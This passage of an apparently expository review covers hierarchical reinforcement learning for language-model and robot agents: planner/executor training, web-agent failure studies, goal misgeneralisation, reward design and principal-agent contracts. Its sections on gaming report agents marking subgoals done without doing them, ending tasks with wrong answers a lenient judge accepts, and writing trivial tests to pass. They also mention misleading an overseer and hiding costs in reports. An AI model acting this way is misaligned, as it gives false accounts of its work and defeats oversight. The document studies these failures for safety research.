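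where $A$ is the action's advantage under subgoal $g$, $o_t$ is now the observation, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\alpha=1$, an action with an advantage of 1 has a weight of about 2.7, and one with an advantage of −1 has a weight of about 0.37. The executor learns to repeat the first much more strongly than the second. A further penalty keeps it close to the policy it learned from recorded data.

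The planner gets no feedback on whether its subgoals earned reward, so training doesn't push it toward subgoals that are easy to complete but useless. That is a risk in methods such as CHER, which rewards the manager for the worker's success. But if the recorded subgoals are poor, the planner cannot improve on them.

Park and Kwon compared training the planner by imitation and the executor by reinforcement learning with the other three combinations. Reinforcement learning for the planner and imitation for the executor performed worst. Reinforcement learning for both gave widely varying results. Imitation for both was competitive on a typical run but failed more often. They conclude that planning needs consistency, which imitation provides, while acting needs practice in recovering from mistakes. HiPER shows that a planner can also learn from reward, at least in the environments that Peng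 and colleagues tested.

The table compares Multi² with Glider, an earlier hierarchical method, and with GRPO. All three use the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Llama 3.1. When Glider learns from new experience, it mainly updates its planner and leaves its executor largely unchanged. ScienceWorld is a text environment with science tasks, and in TextCraft the agent crafts items from recipes. Tasks labeled "new" differ in structure from the training tasks.

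| Test | Multi² | Glider | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.6% | 60.5% | 25.8% |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 30.7% | 34.4% | 4.6% |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 57.9% | 43.6% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 56.4% | 37.9% | 7.5% |
| TextCraft | 35.6% | 9.5% | 5.5% |

Multi² beat Glider on four of the five tests. The comparison with GRPO is weaker evidence about the effect of hierarchy, because the flat agent performed so badly. In Park and Kwon's tests, GRPO reached only 7.5% on familiar ALFWorld tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, it reached 71.1% with a model half that size. The prompts, training and test tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a flat agent can do much better on ALFWorld than Park and Kwon's did.

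Their comparison of the hierarchical agent with a single-level version is a better test of hierarchy. The hierarchical version had clearly higher typical performance on ScienceWorld. Separate weights for the planner and executor also worked better than shared weights.

### Does the plan fail, or the execution?

A designer can test the two levels separately by giving the executor a plan known to be good. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, did this for 104 tasks on live websites. Human experts had marked the essential steps of each task, and the researchers turned these steps into short plans averaging three subgoals each. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, then tried to carry out these plans without further training.

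Even with these plans, it completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of tasks and satisfied the original request in 36.4%. If every plan had three subgoals with equal, independent chances of success, a 38.5% completion rate would imply that each subgoal had about a 73% chance, since $0.73^3\approx0.39$. An executor can therefore complete most individual subgoals and still fail most tasks. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck.

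About 34% of the executor's actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to open a link directly, the page didn't exist 32% of the time. The model's actions were invalid 34% of the time when it had to write out each action and its target in full, but only 2% of the time when it could choose from a numbered list. With the list, however, it tended to choose arbitrarily when it was unsure.

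The model's own plans were usually reasonable but too detailed. Plans written in ordinary language had 5.5 subgoals on average, and 29% of their steps matched nothing in the human plan. Plans in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what each step requires and what it changes, were shorter and closer to the human ones. The executor also did almost as well with the PDDL plans as with the human plans.

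Letting the model revise its plan once, after the agent had explored the site and a subgoal had failed repeatedly, substantially improved both subgoal completion and task success. The revised plans were less similar to the human plans than the original plans were. A good plan depends partly on what the site turns out to contain, which even a human expert's outline may leave out.

Researchers also classify the same failure differently. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in nearly half of its runs, often repeating the same actions, and they attribute this to poor planning. Aghzal and colleagues count repeated actions as an execution failure. When an agent keeps clicking a dead button, the number of clicks doesn't show whether it needs a better subgoal or needs to notice that the page hasn't changed.

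Park and Kwon's results also favour training the executor with reinforcement learning. But Aghzal and colleagues tested small models without task-specific training. The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse, with success rates of 29.2% and 17.3% on the human plans. With a stronger or better-trained executor, planning could be the larger problem.

### Gaming the completion check

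A language model can be wrong when it judges whether an agent has completed a subgoal such as "review the list", whereas a robot's distance from a target can be measured. If the agent earns reward for passing the language model's check, training can favour behaviour that passes without completing the subgoal.

Vague subgoals make it easier for an agent to earn reward without completing them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its own progress and marked "review the list of active to-do items" as complete because it had listed the items in its reasoning. The subgoal didn't require any change on the page. The model was not learning from the result, but an agent rewarded for the same check could learn to write the list and skip the review.

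An agent could also exploit MiRA's milestone checker. In Wang and colleagues' validation, about 21% of the runs marked as completing every milestone failed the task. The checker may have passed milestones that the agent had not completed, or the list may have left out something the task needed. The figure doesn't show which happened, and neither would prove that the agent exploited the checker.

The results that come closest to measuring reward gaming concern the judge of the final result. Training with MiRA reduced the rate at which the agent got stuck from about 33% after imitation alone to about 21%, but the rate at which it stopped and gave an incorrect result rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues suggest this is partly because successful endings earn a large reward, so agents learn to end a task even when they are unsure. The judge also tends to accept a run that reaches the right page,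 often without checking the details of the answer, so an agent could earn the task reward for a wrong answer.

The milestones are probably not the main cause, because Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in all the agents they trained. Some of the increase may not be gaming. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used milestones without training, it got stuck less often, and its rate of wrong endings still rose from 9.5% to 12.0%. An agent that gets stuck less often reaches the end more often, so it has more chances to submit a wrong answer.

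## Checking that sub-policies serve the task

A web agent that submits a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns its reward without doing what the user asked. In a hierarchy, this can happen at several points because the sub-policies have their own rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that sub-agents may act against the top-level agent's real goals, much as people worry that the top-level agent may act against human goals.

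Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry eggs from a table to a sink. Its manager sets subgoals such as "put the egg in the sink", and its worker earns a pseudo-reward for each one it completes. The user also wants the robot to keep away from a stool. Three gaps can open between what the worker does and what the user wants:

| Gap | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training gap | The worker's behaviour and its pseudo-reward | The worker drops the egg beside the sink |
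| Subgoal gap | The pseudo-reward and the task reward | The egg lands in the sink but breaks, and only whole eggs earn task reward |
| Specification gap | The task reward and what people want | Every egg arrives whole, but the robot keeps hitting the stool |

Fixing one problem does not fix the others. With more practice, the robot may get every egg into the sink, but the eggs will still break if the pseudo-reward does not penalize breakage. If the designer adds that penalty, the robot may still hit the stool.

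Fixing one flaw in an agent can make the result worse if another remains. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of its environment and another of the reward. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the environment helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. Similarly, a skilled worker can do more damage than an unskilled one when given a bad subgoal.

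### Sub-policies that learn the wrong goal

A worker that misses its subgoal may lack the skill to reach it, or it may be competently pursuing a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specified.

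In one CoinRun experiment, an agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was somewhere else in testing, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A worker could similarly learn "go east" instead of "go to the door" if every door in training was to the east. The pseudo-reward would be correct, but both habits would earn the same amount of it during training.

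In another experiment, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A manager could make a similar mistake by setting "get a key" as a subgoal when the agent already has enough keys.

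In CoinRun, the agent's value function also learned the wrong goal, but a different one from its policy. It gave the highest value to positions just before the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the policy took the agent straight through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. This could matter for HAAR, which rewards the worker using the manager's value estimates. If those estimates are higher at the wall than at the coin, the worker gets pseudo-reward for going to the wall. However, the CoinRun agent had no manager or worker, so the experiment shows only that a policy and its value function can learn different wrong goals.

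A more specific concern is that a trained network might itself search for ways to achieve a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and the learning algorithm that produced it the base optimiser. Inner alignment is the problem of making the network's own objective match the intended one. A worker trained on a pseudo-reward is not necessarily a mesa-optimiser, because the training algorithm uses that reward and the finished network may only map states to actions. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. There is no direct evidence of mesa-optimisation in the sub-policies of a hierarchy.

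Newer work on goal misgeneralisation mostly concerns agents in general. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that training agents to maximise average return can cause misgeneralisation in grid worlds. Methods that focus training on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy were more robust. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 new environments each, to see whether training history predicts the goals they pursue.

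*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to the manager-worker problem. It studies agents that set their own targets and separates skill at reaching a target from whether the target is valid. An estimator learns to reject targets that the agent can't reach. But a reachable target may still be useless, so a designer also has to check whether reaching it helps with the task.

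### A means that pays too well

A small reward for an intermediate step can change the best policy completely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with three states: a common state with reward 0, a means with reward −1, and an end with a large reward $M$. The agent can stay or try to move on. Each attempt to move from the common state to the means succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$. From the means, the agent can move to the end, which leads back to the common state.

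Suppose $M$ is 20 and $\epsilon$ is 1/98. A full round then takes 100 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19. Now suppose that the designer, hoping to speed up learning, changes the reward at the means from −1 to +1:

| Policy | True reward per step | Reward per step after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 1 |

The agent now does best by staying at the means forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. Any reward above about 0.2 at the means would have the same effect.

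Marklund and colleagues expect problems where the agent can only rarely visit the most rewarding states but can easily return to a useful intermediate state. Their proof that the result is this bad covers only the three-state example, which has no hierarchy. In a hierarchy, the designer can end the subgoal when the worker reaches the intermediate state, so that the manager has to choose again. A manager that learns only from the task reward then gains nothing by sending the worker back there. If the manager's objective also includes the worker's pseudo-reward, as in CHER, it can again have an incentive to keep the worker there.

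Rewards learned from people's choices can have the same flaw. Someone may prefer a robot standing next to the sink with an egg because of what it is about to do. A common method assumes that people compare only the rewards already earned. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also count the value of what comes next, this method can learn the value function and treat it as the reward. The result requires comparisons between single moves from the same state, and enough of them to link all the states. In the example above, using the value function as the reward produces the worst policy whenever $M$ is greater than about 1.01.

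### Costs that the task reward leaves out

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested the specification gap directly on hierarchical agents. In iTHOR, a simulated kitchen, a robot had to carry apples and eggs to a sink. It was also supposed to alternate between the two and to avoid a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. In Rescue World, an agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting another and avoid hazardous zones while carrying them.

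Five agents in each environment learned from only the task reward and the pseudo-reward. None achieved the best possible score for avoiding the stool or the hazards, and only one, in Rescue World, achieved it for the order of deliveries.

In their system, L2HR, a language model writes an additional reward for each level:

$$r_L = r_p(s,o,a) + \tilde r_L(s,o,a), \qquad r_H = r_{\text{opt}}(s,o) + \tilde r_H(o^-,s,o)$$

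Here $r_p$ is the pseudo-reward, $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the task reward collected during subtask $o$, and $o^-$ is the previous subtask. The worker's extra term $\tilde r_L$ can penalise being near the stool during egg subtasks alone. The manager's extra term $\tilde r_H$ can reward choosing an apple after an egg. Qian and colleagues compared this with a single extra reward that depends only on the state and action. The table shows how many agents achieved the best possible score:

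| Extra reward | Rescue World, order | Rescue World, hazards | iTHOR, order | iTHOR, stool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Single | 12.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| One for each level | 76.9% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 75% |

The lower two rows leave out generated rewards that stopped the agent from completing the task, so they overstate how often a newly generated reward works. The samples are also small (76.9% is 10 of 13 agents).

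The single reward made the stool problem worse, with an average score of −35.2 compared with −23.4 for no extra reward. The language model's reward penalised closeness to the stool only when the robot was picking up or putting down an object, so the robot had no reason to avoid the stool on the way.

Qian and colleagues' results are good evidence that hierarchical agents can ignore harms their rewards leave out, and that penalizing those harms at the right level of the hierarchy helps. But people had to specify the stool and the hazards first, so the same robot might still knock over a glass that nobody mentioned.

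### Comparing subgoal success with task return

A designer can narrow down the cause of a failure by measuring two things in the same test episodes: how often the worker reaches its subgoals in time, and how much task reward the whole agent earns. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 for delivering a box and loses 1 for each item it knocks over. The numbers below are invented:

| Subgoal success | Average task return | What happens | What to suspect |
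|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | It delivers every box and knocks over one item per trip | No major fault on these measures, though the task reward may omit a cost |
| 95% | 2 | It delivers every box but knocks over eight items per trip, or follows subgoals to the wrong shelf on eight trips in ten | Harmful means or bad subgoals |
| 30% | 9 | It stops short of most targets but still delivers every box with one item knocked over | Subgoals that work as arbitrary signals, or a success test that is too strict |
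| 30% | 2 | It gets stuck on eight trips in ten | A weak worker, unreachable subgoals or a faulty success test |

When subgoal success is high but return is low, the worker is earning its pseudo-reward in a way that hurts task performance. For example, in Sutton and colleagues' two-room grid, the shortest-path option reached the hallway by crossing the penalty region.

If the worker rarely reaches its subgoals but return is high, it is less clear that anything is wrong. The manager may have learned that setting a subgoal ten metres north makes the worker go through a door three metres away. The worker never reaches the subgoal, but setting it still has a useful effect. Subgoals can also be unnecessary, as some milestones were in many of MiRA's successful runs.

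To judge whether a return is high or low, the designer needs a reference, such as the return of a good flat agent on the same task. The designer can also compare episodes in which the worker reached its subgoals with those in which it missed them. If the average return is 9 in both groups, reaching the subgoals has little to do with success.

### Separating the causes

The two measurements can't distinguish every cause of a low return. In the warehouse, harmful means and bad subgoals both gave a return of 2. To tell them apart, the designer can replace the manager's choices with fixed subgoals from an expert. If the return rises to 9, the manager was choosing badly. If the worker still reaches 95% of its subgoals but the return stays at 2, the likely problem is how the worker reaches them. Aghzal and colleagues applied the same idea to web agents when they tested them with human plans.

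Giving the worker subgoals from an expert can also reveal that the manager's subgoals are arbitrary signals. Suppose the worker normally covers only a third of the distance its manager requests. If the expert asks for three metres north, the worker stops after one. The original manager and worker can coordinate using these requests, but a person would misread them.

Another test is to freeze the worker, so that its response to subgoals can't change, and train a new manager on the task reward. If the return recovers, the worker already had the skills it needed. If it doesn't, the worker may lack a necessary skill, or the new manager may need more training.

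The designer can check for goal misgeneralisation by testing the worker on subgoals it has not practised. Suppose every door in training was to the east, and the designer now puts one to the west. A worker that walks smoothly to the east wall in 18 of 20 trials has probably learned the wrong goal. One that wanders or gets stuck probably lacks the skill to reach the door.

The designer should also count side effects separately from both rewards, for example by recording contacts with the stool per delivery, because a robot can reach every subgoal and earn the highest possible task return while hitting the stool on every trip. A separate count will still miss any harms that nobody thought to record.

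### The argument for an obedient worker

Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding rewards a worker only for reaching its subgoal. One argument for this is that it makes responsibility clear. If the worker reaches its subgoal and the task still fails, the manager must have chosen the wrong subgoal. That conclusion follows only if the subgoal covers everything that matters. If a robot delivers an egg but hits a stool, both the worker and the manager may have maximised their rewards. In that case, the fault lies with the designer, who left the stool out of those rewards.

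Another argument is that an obedient worker is easier to correct. If it gains nothing from what happens after the current subgoal, it has no incentive to prevent the manager from changing course. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give a precise version of this idea for single steps. Their agent chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that this agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does.

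In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, held-out tests. Training with MONA produced much better code, although the measured reward was lower.

A worker that pursues a subgoal for ten steps gets only part of this protection. It learns from all ten steps, so it may still use an early step to set up a trick for a later one. Obedience removes only the incentive to affect what happens after the subgoal ends. HAAR restores that incentive because the manager's advantage includes the value of the state where the worker finishes.

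Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with their method may miss excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and that it can still cheat within a single step, for instance by misleading the overseer.

Obedience also assumes that the manager usually chooses well. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a person and tries to infer what the person wants. It proves that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the person always gives the best order.

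This result requires the robot to have an accurate model of what matters to the person. Suppose a manager orders a worker through door A, for a return of 4, while the worker estimates that door B would bring 7. Disobeying gains 3 if the estimate is right. But if the worker's model leaves out a wet floor behind door B that reduces the return by 8, the actual return is −1, and disobeying loses 5. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots with imperfect models err on the side of obedience. Their proofs assume that the person knows the true reward. A manager in a hierarchy is still learning about the task, so it may give bad orders more often, especially early in training.

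Accepting correction also differs from following every order. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls an agent corrigible if it defers to legitimate authority, and submissive if it follows any instruction, including a malicious one. According to the paper, designing agents that are corrigible but still resist misuse is an unsolved problem.

### The argument for a worker that shares the task's costs

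One reason to give a worker some of the task's penalties is that it can observe things the manager may miss. A manager that chooses a subgoal every ten steps may not observe a stool that the worker passes on the third step. The worker also controls its own path, so a penalty for touching the stool can work like Ahilan and Dayan's penalty for collisions.

However, the penalty has to be the right size. If reaching the subgoal gives the worker a reward of 3 but the expected collision penalty is 4, the worker will do better by standing still. The manager then receives only a missed subgoal, which may not show whether the route was dangerous or the worker was incapable. Recording the expected collision penalty along with the missed subgoal would help distinguish the two.

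Giving the worker the whole task reward doesn't always help. It did in FeUdal Networks, but the workers in HiMPo, the system for teams, did much better without it in the hard foraging task. A more cautious choice is to pass down only specific penalties that the worker controls, so that the subgoal remains its main objective.

### What a readable subgoal reveals

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that hierarchical reinforcement learning could make agents easier to supervise. People would reward a top-level agent for a few long, abstract actions, and that agent would give its sub-agents more frequent rewards. Klissarov and colleagues add that people may be able to follow and correct an agent through skills such as "reach the stairs", but caution that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour people can interpret.

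Reading subgoals could take much less effort than watching the robot. In iTHOR, the robot completes eight subtasks of up to about 30 steps each, so a person could read eight subgoals instead of watching up to about 240 steps. From the list, the person could tell whether the robot alternated between apples and eggs, but not whether it approached the stool, because the robot could follow "put the egg in the sink" by a safe route or an unsafe one.

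A supervisor may also lack information that the worker has. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that language-model agents can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so what a lower-level agent has seen becomes its private information. A web agent might see a warning about extra charges and report only that it has finished the purchase. A more useful report would include the cost and anything unexpected on the page.

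A readable subgoal can also mislead if the worker doesn't follow it. HiPER's agent, for example, abandoned the subgoal "find and cool a cup" before cooling the cup. Director's decoded pictures can leave out details such as speed. People should therefore compare subgoals with the worker's behaviour before relying on them.

There is no direct evidence that subgoals help people catch failures. Qian and colleagues asked 30 people to rate agents' behaviour, but the participants watched videos and did not supervise the agents through their subgoals. In Rescue World, participants rated delivery order an average of 4.76 out of 5 for agents with separate rewards and 2.42 for agents with a single extra reward. These ratings support L2HR's rewards, but not the claim about supervision. A direct test would show the same failures to two groups, one with the subgoals and one with only the actions, and compare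 how many each group noticed.

### Paying learning agents through contracts

In most hierarchies, the designer can write the worker's reward. That may be impossible when the agents belong to different organisations. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead let a principal, which plays the manager's role, offer payments to an agent with a reward of its own. The principal sees the outcome $o$ but not the agent's action $a$, and it offers a contract that sets a payment $b(o)$ for each outcome. Payments can't be negative. The two rewards are

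$$\text{principal: } r^p(s,o)-b(o), \qquad \text{agent: } r(s,a)+b(o)$$

In one step of their example, the agent can make an effort that costs 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9, or make no effort and succeed with probability 0.1. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. A payment of $b$ for success makes the effort worthwhile if

$$0.9b-0.8\ge0.1b$$

so the principal has to pay at least 1. Its expected reward with this payment is $0.9\times(14/9-1)=0.5$, compared with about 0.16 if it pays nothing.

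For longer tasks, Ivanov and colleagues alternate between finding the agent's best response to the contracts and finding the principal's best contracts for that response. If both calculations are exact, the method reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most $T+1$ rounds for a task of $T$ steps. In this equilibrium, each side's policy is the best response to the other's from every point in the task.

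They also trained neural networks to do this in the Coin Game. Two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid, and each earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for the other colour. The agents earn more in total if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish agents collect both colours. The principal learned contracts that brought the total close to the best possible, with payments of just over 30% of the agents' combined reward. New agents trained under these contracts followed the principal's recommendations in about 80–90% of states. Sharing out the same amount as a fixed proportion of the total reward worked much less well.

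The principal had access to the agents' value estimates while it learned the contracts, but not when Ivanov and colleagues tested those contracts on the new agents. In the Coin Game, the principal could observe the agents' actions, so this experiment did not test payments for hidden effort. A contract based on outcomes also does not close the specification gap. If neither the outcome nor the principal's reward reflects a broken stool, the agent loses nothing by breaking it.

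Later studies let more of the parties learn. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), the principal and several agents all learn under contracts that give each agent a share of its reward. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a principal chooses rewards for an agent that solves problems and another that audits it, taking into account how both will adapt. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) trains a principal for 3,000 episodes to choose among 21 possible shares for a language-model agent. The principal settled close to the share theory predicted, but the agent was already trained and could not adapt further.

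A language model won't necessarily respond to an offer of payment. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023) in which a model's earlier alignment training could override the preference of the user it was shopping for. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring how much the agent's behaviour changes with the contract. If doubling the payment for a careful search leaves the agent's searches unchanged, the contract is not controlling its effort.
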